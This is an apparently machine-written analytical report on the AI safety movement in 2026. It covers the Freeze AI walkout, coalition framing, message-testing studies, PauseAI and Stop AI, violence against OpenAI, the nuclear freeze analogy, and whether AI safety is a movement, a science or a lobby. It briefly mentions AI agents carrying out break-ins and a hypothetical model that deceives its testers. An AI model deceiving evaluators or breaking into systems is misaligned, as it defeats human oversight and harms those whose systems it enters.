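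In the usual boomerang, local groups start the campaign, as E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* explains. The coalition is closer to the pattern in *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017), where international organizations that can't change an international policy start the campaign and then turn to local groups. This can extend a campaign's reach quickly, but the local members may not have helped choose its aims. The coalition's five steering organizations are Mila (Bengio's institute in Montreal) and four groups with American founders or donors.

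Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement on AI, and presents Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30, 2026, he proposed a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The G20's leaders will meet in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027.

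Unlike the institute network's founders, the G20 includes China, India and Brazil. But its members decide by consensus and can't bind one another. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain could go ahead with only the willing countries, but if the United States and China stayed out, the agreement would leave out about 90% of the computing power that the UN panel counted.

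The compact may delay the law that British campaigners want at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces an AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament. The government is going abroad first and asking Parliament to wait, whereas in a boomerang activists go abroad because their government won't act. Ministers could reply that most leading developers are American, so a British law would do little to slow them.

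The Manchester summit could still produce AI safety's first boomerang. For that to happen, American groups that have failed to get binding rules from the White House would have to persuade other G20 governments to demand them, perhaps by making market access conditional on safety checks, and Washington would have to give way. If every country signs because the compact requires nothing new, the result will be another case of diffusion.

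## The Freeze AI walkout and the search for a broad coalition

Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind the American rallies of October 2026, wants binding federal rules on AI and hopes to get them by winning over voters. Few Americans protest because they fear extinction, but many more have some other complaint about AI, such as a lost job, a child attached to a chatbot or a higher electricity bill. Irreplaceable is trying to bring these people into one movement.

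In 1986 David Snow and three colleagues described four ways in which movements connect their account of a problem with what potential supporters already believe or care about. They called this frame alignment. The AI examples below are a new application of their idea.

Frame bridging connects two compatible but separate concerns. The digital rights group Fight for the Future has campaigned against the use of AI for surveillance and war. In the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), director Evan Greer urged people to distrust AI executives but believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. Greer's supporters could take up this concern while still opposing the use of AI for surveillance and war.

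Frame amplification strengthens a value or belief that people already hold. In October a sign outside OpenAI's San Francisco office read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", an appeal to the common belief that the public should choose who makes its rules.

Frame extension widens a movement's concerns beyond its original purpose. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben did this in *A human environmentalism* (2026), a newsletter that he called a digression. He objects to AI because data centers pollute, a familiar concern for environmentalists, but also because AI threatens jobs, might kill billions of people and could damage what it means to be human.

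Frame transformation means replacing the way people understand something. PauseAI has to attempt this with anyone who enjoys ChatGPT, because that person would need to see a helpful product as an early version of something that could kill them.

Frame bridging requires new supporters to change their views the least, and frame transformation the most. Frame extension brings in people with other priorities, which can cause conflict later. According to Benford and Snow's review of framing research, extension led to quarrels over ideological purity and turf in the nuclear disarmament movement.

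### A say, a stake and a slowdown

Irreplaceable has three aims, which it calls a say, a stake and a slowdown. A say means that ordinary Americans, not companies, decide how and where AI gets used. A stake means an economy that works for everyone. A slowdown means preventing the development of AI that poses existential risks. Only the slowdown is a traditional goal of AI safety, and someone who cares only about layoffs can join for the stake.

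In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable intends to build a base in 2026, agree on a federal agenda with labor, climate, consumer and child safety groups in 2027, and press candidates to endorse it in 2028. It wants a new president and Congress to act in 2029, so that binding rules are law by January 1, 2030. This timetable realistically allows for Trump being president until January 2029. But it is very slow for anyone who thinks, as the PauseAI volunteer Laiba Rehman does, that extinction could come within two years.

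For its first big action, Irreplaceable chose a more urgent slogan, "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quoted warnings from Evan Hubinger, Jacob Coxon, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, then accused AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, harming the climate and spying on communities. By quoting insiders, Irreplaceable could raise the danger of extinction without relying on activists' authority.

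The walkout had 18 partners at first, and a later version of Irreplaceable's page lists 22. They include climate groups such as the Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United, and the women's groups Women's March and UltraViolet. Only a few, among them Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, exist to campaign about AI.

Most of the well-known partners are on the political left. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) attracted a politically broader group that March. Its endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and PauseAI. But endorsing a declaration takes much less effort than getting members to leave work or class.

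### Who walked out

Irreplaceable had recruited student leaders for walkouts at more than 100 colleges, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted walkouts across 50 cities and campuses, including Los Angeles and New York. Two days earlier, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) had reported plans for one in Boston.

The national turnout is unknown. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, some with signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". If every site had drawn that many, the total would have been about 1,200. That could be far too low, since a student walkout ought to draw more people on a campus than outside an office on a Tuesday. Even so, two dozen people was a weak turnout at the best-known AI company six weeks after Coxon's resignation.

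London had two larger marches that autumn, with very different messages. PauseAI's march on November 21, which drew hundreds of people and possibly about 1,000, demanded a moratorium on advanced AI. Two weeks later, as Mills describes, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through the city behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed complaints about misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, but did not mention human extinction. It offered places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs.

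The narrower message therefore drew at least as large a crowd as the broader one. This is only weak evidence that extinction is the better message, because PauseAI had gained a lot of support in September. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that only two people had attended the group's first protest in 2023, and that after Coxon's warning "suddenly the message clicks".

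If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the November crowd was at most a twentieth of the new sign-ups, even on the higher estimate. Signing up may have meant only leaving an email address, and many of those people probably live far from London. Campaigners who want to know what will bring people onto the streets need to be careful with evidence from clicks or surveys.

### Which messages move people

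The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a program to develop campaigns with messages that move people "from concern to action". Two tests of such messages suggest that extinction is a poor theme for them.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

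Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The group had registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterward.

| | American message test | British trial |
|---|---|---|
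| Best result | Jobs, followed by children | Environmental harm, 100 on an index |
| Job losses | First of six themes | 58 |
| Human extinction | Last of six themes | 14, the lowest score |
| Real action measured | None | More than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation |

The American ranking is weaker evidence about mobilization than it seems, because the method forces people to choose among messages and can identify the most popular one even if none would get anybody to a meeting. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer, because many felt it was up to them to retrain. Job losses did worse in the British trial, which asked about willingness to act. The American test also had no environmental theme, so it can't show whether Americans would have put the environment first too.

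Trippenbach and colleagues claim that extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in their own results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, the group a campus walkout most needs. Several of the researchers work for organizations that campaign on AI, including the Seismic Foundation, which endorsed the Pro-Human declaration.

Signing the petition in the British trial was a real action, but it took seconds, and the participants had just read about AI. The overall share of signers also doesn't show which harm persuaded them. Both tests came before the break-ins and resignations of 2026, which may have made extinction seem less remote.

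A more basic problem with choosing a message by its average appeal is that a movement doesn't need most people to march. If warnings of extinction had no effect on 999 of every 1,000 American adults but persuaded the other one to volunteer every weekend, the movement would have more than 250,000 volunteers. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI safety were moved by warnings of mortal danger, and suggest that such people are unusual. Messages about jobs and children are probably better for winning votes and signatures, but the tests don't show that they are better for finding organizers.

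### The case against a mass movement

Leicht argued in September 2025 that AI safety advocates should not build a popular movement. He expected the arguments about loss of control to attract too few people, so organizers would have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality and the environment. He thought those issues, which are easier to campaign on, would gradually take over the movement.

His other main concern was that the right policies keep changing. A rule that made sense for one generation of AI models may be useless for the next. Experts can revise their proposals quickly, but people who have marched for a demand may see any revision as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. An AI safety movement couldn't measure reductions in extinction risk like this, so it would have no agreed way to tell whether it should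 change course.

Leicht also feared that organized support would devalue the support that already exists. Politicians care about a few thousand callers because they take the calls as a sign of what many other voters think. If politicians learned that AI safety's donors had paid to organize the callers, they could ignore those callers and might then ignore sincere ones too. He preferred narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

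Supporters of a movement told Leicht that votes count no matter who motivated the voters. Trippenbach and colleagues add that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and lobbyists mostly decide it, and those in Washington currently favor the AI industry. On this view, expert advice needs public pressure behind it.

The events of 2026 support some of Leicht's argument. The signs about water outside OpenAI's office are what he predicted, and a coalition of this kind could win cheaper electricity and then disband. His worry about changing policies applies less to a freeze than to a technical threshold. A demand to stop where we are now doesn't go out of date, although it gets harder to meet as companies grow. The claim that donors produced the public alarm has also become less plausible, because much of the alarm followed break-ins by AI agents and warnings from the companies' own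 staff.

Capture by other issues might even be useful. Training advanced AI takes enormous amounts of electricity and computing power, so neighbors who block a data center may slow AI development whatever their reasons. But their opposition could just push the data center to another state or country.

### Is Irreplaceable a front?

Irreplaceable launched on August 28, and within a week it faced the charge that donors had manufactured the movement. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026), an article on the cryptocurrency news site Protos, said the group's "ostensibly grassroots" campaign could serve effective altruism's agenda.

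Wise had three main pieces of evidence. Jeremy Ornstein, the Irreplaceable strategist who later led the rally at OpenAI's office, also worked for the Center for AI Safety, which Wise describes as funded by effective altruism. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had written on the effective altruism forum that Irreplaceable originated at the Center for AI Safety. Irreplaceable was also offering organizers $2,000 a week without naming its donors.

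The forum post is the strongest evidence, because its author was praising Ornstein's work and had no obvious reason to invent the connection. It is consistent with KQED's report that the founders came from other movements, since the center could have started the project and then recruited experienced organizers to lead it. The pay is much weaker evidence, because unions and environmental groups also employ organizers. Wise did not identify any donor, so the claim that effective altruists fund Irreplaceable remains a guess.

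A front also conceals its purpose, which Irreplaceable has not done. On its home page, Irreplaceable calls for a slowdown to prevent existential risks, and on a recruitment page it says it wants to prevent dangerous superintelligence. Partners such as National Nurses United and Public Citizen have their own members and leaders, and can leave if they feel used.

On this evidence, Irreplaceable has roots in AI safety but is not a front for it. It resembles McCarthy and Zald's professional movement organizations, with paid staff who look for supporters among people with existing grievances. Publishing a list of its donors would address much of the remaining suspicion. Irreplaceable will face a harder test if Congress offers the coalition protection for workers but no limits on advanced AI, because it would have to choose between its own priorities and those of most of its partners.

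### Stop AI and the attack on Altman's home

A broad movement may also attract people whose methods its leaders reject. A movement's extreme wing can help or harm its moderates, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. Herbert Haines, who developed the idea in the 1980s, found that moderate civil rights organizations in the United States received more outside money as Black radicals became more prominent, probably because donors preferred the moderates to the radicals. The effect is harmful when the public blames the whole movement for what its radicals do. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if people can tell the two apart.

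Building a broad coalition is difficult with PauseAI and Stop AI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the split between them. Two people formerly involved in PauseAI founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

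In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Stop AI's other cofounder was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had disappeared after an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence and allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly tried to smash the doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over two years. One read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", but PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether talking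 about violence would get him banned, then stopped posting after he was told it would.

Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but ended up answering questions about the firebombing instead. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent protest was now more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

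Goldman also interviewed two outside observers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, thinks constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalize young and anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring public concerns can itself push a few people toward violence.

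Weiss-Blatt's argument deserves an answer, since someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone might conclude that violence is justified. But many AI researchers take the danger seriously, so it would be strange not to talk about it. Sizemore's answer is better: frightened people need something lawful and useful to do. However, nobody has tested whether joining a protest group makes violence less likely.

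PauseAI's London march in November was larger than the one in February, so the attack did not visibly stop the group from growing. Too much happened between the two marches to tell whether the second would have been larger without the attack. Turnout also doesn't measure whether politicians or donors became more wary. A positive effect is also possible, because a demand to freeze AI makes outside audits seem moderate, but there is no direct evidence of this.

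### The nuclear freeze as a model

Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the American nuclear freeze movement, as does the journalist Garrison Lovely, who wants AI's opponents to copy that movement. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) attributes the idea's success partly to its simplicity. People didn't need to understand missile designs to support it, and it would have held the Soviets to the same terms as the Americans.

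Activists in western Massachusetts put the proposal on the ballot in three state Senate districts that year. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Similar measures later passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate. On June 12, 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York. The coalition included Catholic bishops, labor unions and retired admirals.

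Comparing that crowd with two dozen people outside OpenAI would be unfair, because the march took place more than two years after Forsberg began circulating her proposal, while Irreplaceable held its walkout less than two months after launching.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. Two governments controlled nearly all nuclear weapons, whereas several private companies and at least two countries are developing advanced AI. Irreplaceable's plan ends with American legislation, so opponents can say that it would let China catch up. Forsberg avoided the equivalent objection by including the Soviet Union. Her supporters also had to agree on only one demand, while Irreplaceable has three. Many Americans in 1982 could remember Hiroshima or the bombed cities of Europe, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out, but nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI. Unlike nuclear missiles, AI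 also helps people with everyday tasks such as homework.

The freeze campaign also achieved less than Irreplaceable implies by telling supporters that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink". The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported the freeze. The superpowers agreed to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The marchers never got a freeze, though they may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate.

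The Massachusetts ballots may be the most useful part of the nuclear freeze model. Lovely treats them as proof that the nuclear freeze appealed to both parties, and they gave campaigners a count of actual votes before the Central Park rally. The November 2026 votes against data centers show that AI's opponents can already win locally, but people who oppose a nearby data center may not support freezing AI. A ballot question on an AI freeze, in one Republican and one Democratic district, would show how many of those voters do.

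## Movement, scientific field or lobby

Irreplaceable organizes rallies, MATS trains researchers and Public First pays for election ads. People who worry about advanced AI run all three, but the groups' work differs so much that observers have called AI safety a social movement, a scientific field and a lobby.

The label people choose for AI safety affects how they explain its growth. They tend to credit a movement's growth to grievances and organizers, a scientific field's to good questions and reliable results, and a lobby's to money.

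Whether AI safety is a movement, a scientific field or a lobby affects what outsiders can reasonably demand of it. Suppose METR reports that a new model deceives its testers. If the report is science, other researchers should be able to check METR's methods. If it is lobbying, officials need to know who funds METR and what those funders want. If METR speaks for a movement, officials may ask how many people it represents.

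### What each label requires

Diani's definition of a social movement requires an informal network, a shared identity and a conflict, so a single organization is never a movement. Diani thinks that calling Common Cause, an American citizens' group, a "professional social movement" adds little to calling it a public interest group. But an interest group can belong to a movement without protesting if it works with the others in the movement, takes their side in the conflict, and is seen as one of them by itself and by others. A coalition is not a movement, because its members cooperate for a particular purpose without coming to share an identity.

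Political scientists usually define an interest group as an organization that tries to influence government policy without seeking to govern. Here, a lobby means one or more such groups. An organization can therefore be part of both a movement and a lobby.

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) adapted social movement theory to scholarship. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program against resistance from other scholars. Without that resistance, the researchers are doing ordinary science. Members of these movements usually risk their reputations rather than imprisonment. The movements are temporary, and a successful one may become an established field.

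### Frickel and Gross's four propositions

AI safety's founders took an early interest in this theory. In July 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, interviewed Frickel for the institute's website. In the interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel said the theory might one day serve as a "recipe" for academics who wanted to change the direction of their discipline. If people in AI safety followed the recipe, a good fit between the theory and the field would be less impressive, but a single interview doesn't show that they did.

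Frickel and Gross's first proposition is that an intellectual movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of the day. Breaking with colleagues is risky, and established scholars are best able to take that risk. AI safety mostly did not begin this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky was self-taught and had no academic post. Bostrom had one at Oxford, but in philosophy. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, founded his Berkeley center only in 2016, and Hinton began warning the public about extinction in 2023. The proposition explains AI safety's acceptance better than its emergence. Frickel and Gross's reasoning about risk does suggest why an outsider could start AI safety, since Yudkowsky had no academic career to lose.

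Frickel and Gross next propose that success depends on access to resources, including money, jobs, prestige and places to publish. AI safety got money from a few donors and published on its own forums long before it had much prestige. They also expect a movement's members to need secure academic posts eventually. Such posts have mattered less in AI because so much of the discipline has left the universities. Transformer recounts that less than a decade ago a handful of specialized chips was enough to train a language model. By 2025 a leading model needed more than 100,000.

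Safety researchers who want to study the best models now depend on the companies that own them. This gives the companies some control over what the field can publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

The theory also gives great weight to recruitment settings, where members have sustained contact with possible recruits. In most disciplines these are departments and laboratories with graduate students. People in AI safety built substitutes outside the universities, such as forums, student groups and fellowships. A MATS fellow learns from a mentor much as a doctoral student does from a supervisor. Academics were drawn in too. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why language researchers were taking up interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders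 need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

This proposition fits AI safety best, but donors paid for many of the settings where contact happened, so the effects of contact and money are hard to separate. Researchers could try to separate them by comparing universities where students started AI safety groups early with similar universities where they didn't. A student group costs very little, so a large difference in how many graduates joined the field would suggest that contact mattered more than money.

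Finally, Frickel and Gross expect a movement to do better if it frames its ideas to suit the concerns of people in the discipline. The frame has to fit how scholars see themselves, define who belongs to the movement, include a story about its origins and set it apart from rivals. Some early arguments on LessWrong failed badly at this, such as the claim that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. David Krueger wrote that such claims led some established researchers to dismiss the forum's writers as overconfident beginners.

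According to Taillandier and colleagues, Russell presented safety as basic engineering that AI research had neglected. In 2016 Dario Amodei and co-authors published a list of practical problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. An engineer could work on such problems without believing anything about superintelligence. The frame probably helped, but it left out the most disputed claims, and few published safety papers are mainly about deception or loss of control.

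Three of the four propositions therefore fit AI safety reasonably well, and the one about high-status scholars fits only its later years. None of the four can be used to judge whether AI safety's ideas are right. *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, explains that Frickel and Gross deliberately treat the acceptance of an idea as the result of social processes, not of its truth. Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but not enough, because the ideas that win have champions who build alliances.

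### Classifying the parts

The table applies all three sets of criteria to AI safety as it stood in late 2026. The judgments are this report's own.

| Part of AI safety | Social movement? | Scientific/intellectual movement? | Lobby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Partly: close networks and some shared identity, but most papers oppose nobody | Yes, but less clearly as resistance fades | No: most papers ask nothing of governments |
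| Company safety teams | Partly: many members have ties to the movement but work for companies that it opposes | Partly: they share the research program, but employers can block publication | Not themselves, though their employers lobby |
| Policy organizations | Partly: they have had organized opponents since 2024, but some avoid the movement's identity | Weakly: they do research, mainly to change policy | Yes |
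| Protest groups | Yes | No | Partly: PauseAI also petitions and meets lawmakers |

Some organizations belong in more than one row. Leicht noted in 2025 that MATS, known for training researchers, was also steering people into building a popular movement.

The answers would have been simpler in 2015. AI safety then consisted mostly of technical and philosophical research, which had a program and met considerable resistance, so Frickel and Gross's label fit nearly all of it. Its members shared an identity, but their conflict was mainly with other scholars over what to study. They had few policy organizations and almost no protest groups. OpenAI was founded that December with safety among its stated aims, so the AI companies were not yet obvious opponents.

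In May 2024 Frazier could not say whether AI safety was a movement that could mobilize the public or just a collection of people with rather vague concerns. He expected the next few months to provide a test. The fight over SB 1047 that summer gave AI safety organized opponents, which Diani's definition of a social movement requires, but large protests came only in 2026.

Technical research has changed in the other direction. It now looks less like an intellectual movement and more like an ordinary science, because more computer scientists accept it as a normal subject. The term "intellectual movement" suited most of AI safety in 2015, but it now suits only part of it.

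### The case for each label

The best argument for calling AI safety a movement is that people in very different jobs treat one another as allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 at which MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke. A month earlier, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had spent years treating public persuasion as a distraction, had met Senator Bernie Sanders. When Coxon resigned that September, two Anthropic employees publicly backed him. Diani doesn't expect people in a movement to agree about tactics, so their different jobs don't weaken the argument.

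AI safety may also have hidden supporters. Frickel, Torcasso and Anderson (2015), in *The Organization of Expert Activism*, point out that experts who help movements are hard to identify, and call their activity "shadow mobilization". Some company researchers may be helping AI safety campaigners in this way, though such help is difficult to count and people can easily assume it exists without evidence.

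Shared identity is the weak point in this case. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. An organization that depends on its credibility with officials has good reason to keep its distance from angry campaigners. Irreplaceable's union and climate partners aren't clearly part of the movement either. By Diani's standard, they are a coalition until their members see themselves as on the same side in a longer conflict.

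The case for calling AI safety a scientific field rests on how most people in it spend their time. More than half of the people in the 2025 headcount did technical research, and much of it would be useful even if nobody feared extinction. Many of them chose the subject for moral reasons, but so did many cancer researchers, and that doesn't make their results less scientific. The lack of independent checking is a better objection, because researchers who want the authority of science have to let outsiders test their claims.

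Those who call AI safety a lobby are usually its opponents. *The past and future of AI safety*, published by From the New World, describes a movement "heavily backed by billionaires". The term "lobby" fits the policy organizations well. A few donors funded much of their work and helped pay for advisers in Congress, and one network spent millions on the midterms.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, made a related criticism from inside the field, arguing that AI safety had focused too much on fundraising and private deals. He said outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when those motives tend to produce the same results as deliberately seeking power.

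Plenty of respectable charities lobby, so calling AI safety a lobby isn't an accusation in itself. The important question is whom a lobby serves, and AI safety's policy organizations claim to serve everyone's interests.

### Does safety leave the industry's power intact?

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, argue that debates about AI can serve the industry even when participants want to restrain it. In the industry they describe, a small group of companies and financiers invest in one another and control the chips, data centers and cloud services. They call a debate a "decoy" if it draws attention away from this concentration of power, whether or not anyone intends it to. They list five decoys: debates about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, how to make it safe and how to regulate it.

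The safety decoy works roughly like this. If the main danger is a technical fault in some future AI, the companies building AI seem best placed to fix it, and to do that they need more money and computing power. Their safety work reassures the public, and a reputation for safety helps them sell products. Meanwhile, hardly anyone asks whether a few companies should control so much of the economy.

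The companies' history is good evidence for this view. Worries about dangerous AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and most of Anthropic's leaders left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting those dangers. This left two companies racing each other. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, compared the situation to learning that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, had already blamed effective altruism's influence for a race to spread harmful systems.

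The industry's campaign against SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it would be odd if talk of safety simply helped the leading companies. Vertesi and colleagues could answer that companies support rules they helped to write and oppose others. That is plausible, but if a company's support and its opposition both fit the argument, neither is evidence for it.

A testable version of the claim would be that safety rules never reduce the leading companies' share of computing power or their control over it. So far this seems correct, since SB 53 and the White House Accord don't change who owns the data centers. Even a freeze might protect the leading companies by stopping others from catching up.

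Safety work can leave ownership of AI unchanged without being a decoy, just as a fire code saves lives without changing who owns the building. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can reasonably work on preventing that before working on who owns it. The critique that safety distracts from questions of power is strongest against company safety teams and voluntary promises, where the industry decides how much to give up. It is weakest against protest groups such as Irreplaceable, whose demand that the public should decide how AI gets used is a demand about power.

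### One field with many players

Fligstein and McAdam's *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* offers a way to describe these parts together without choosing one label. A strategic action field is an arena, rather than a field of study, in which people and organizations take account of one another, roughly agree on what is at stake and what the rules are, and compete for advantage. Incumbents have the most influence, and the rules tend to favor them. Challengers have less influence and usually follow the rules while they wait for an opportunity to gain more. Some fields also have governance units, such as trade associations, which oversee the rules and generally protect the incumbents.

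Fligstein and McAdam describe fields as nested inside one another. They were not writing about AI safety, but their idea helps to place the company safety teams that fit awkwardly in the table. Inside Anthropic or OpenAI, a safety team may be a challenger that competes with product teams for computing power. In the wider dispute over how to govern AI, the same people work for an incumbent, and PauseAI is the challenger.

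This description is clearer, but knowing that AI safety has incumbents and challengers does not explain why it grew after 2015. *Strategic action fields* (2012), a post on the social theory blog Understanding Society, places the approach at the level of "social ontology", the question of what kinds of things the social world contains.

Fligstein and McAdam go further in some of their propositions. They expect a new field to become hierarchical if resources are very unequal at the start, and to rely on coalitions if its groups are of similar size. AI safety's private money came largely from one donor, and some effective altruists felt that their leaders had moved toward AI without them. The partners in the Freeze AI walkout had their own members and money, and formed a coalition. Both cases fit, though resource mobilization theorists would have expected much the same.

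Fligstein and McAdam's claim that crises usually come from shocks in neighboring fields is harder to test. ChatGPT's release and the collapse of FTX both fit the claim, but almost any important event happens in some neighboring field. They also admit that outcomes are hardest to predict while a field is still forming, as AI governance has been since 2023.

Goldstone and Useem (2012), in *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, criticize the theory for leaving out both. Values seem to matter in AI safety. Fligstein and McAdam think that fields are fundamentally about who gets what, yet Coxon gave up shares when he resigned. He might have been seeking influence instead of money, but if getting one's way on a moral question counts as an advantage, then everybody is always competing for advantage.

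The outside auditors required by the White House Accord will provide a fairer test of Fligstein and McAdam's theory. The auditors resemble governance units, since the companies have agreed to hire them, so Fligstein and McAdam would expect them to protect the leading companies. If an auditor publicly objects to a model that a leading company wants to release, and the company delays it, that would count against the theory. If the auditors approve everything their clients build, that would count in the theory's favor, unless other outside testers also find the models safe.
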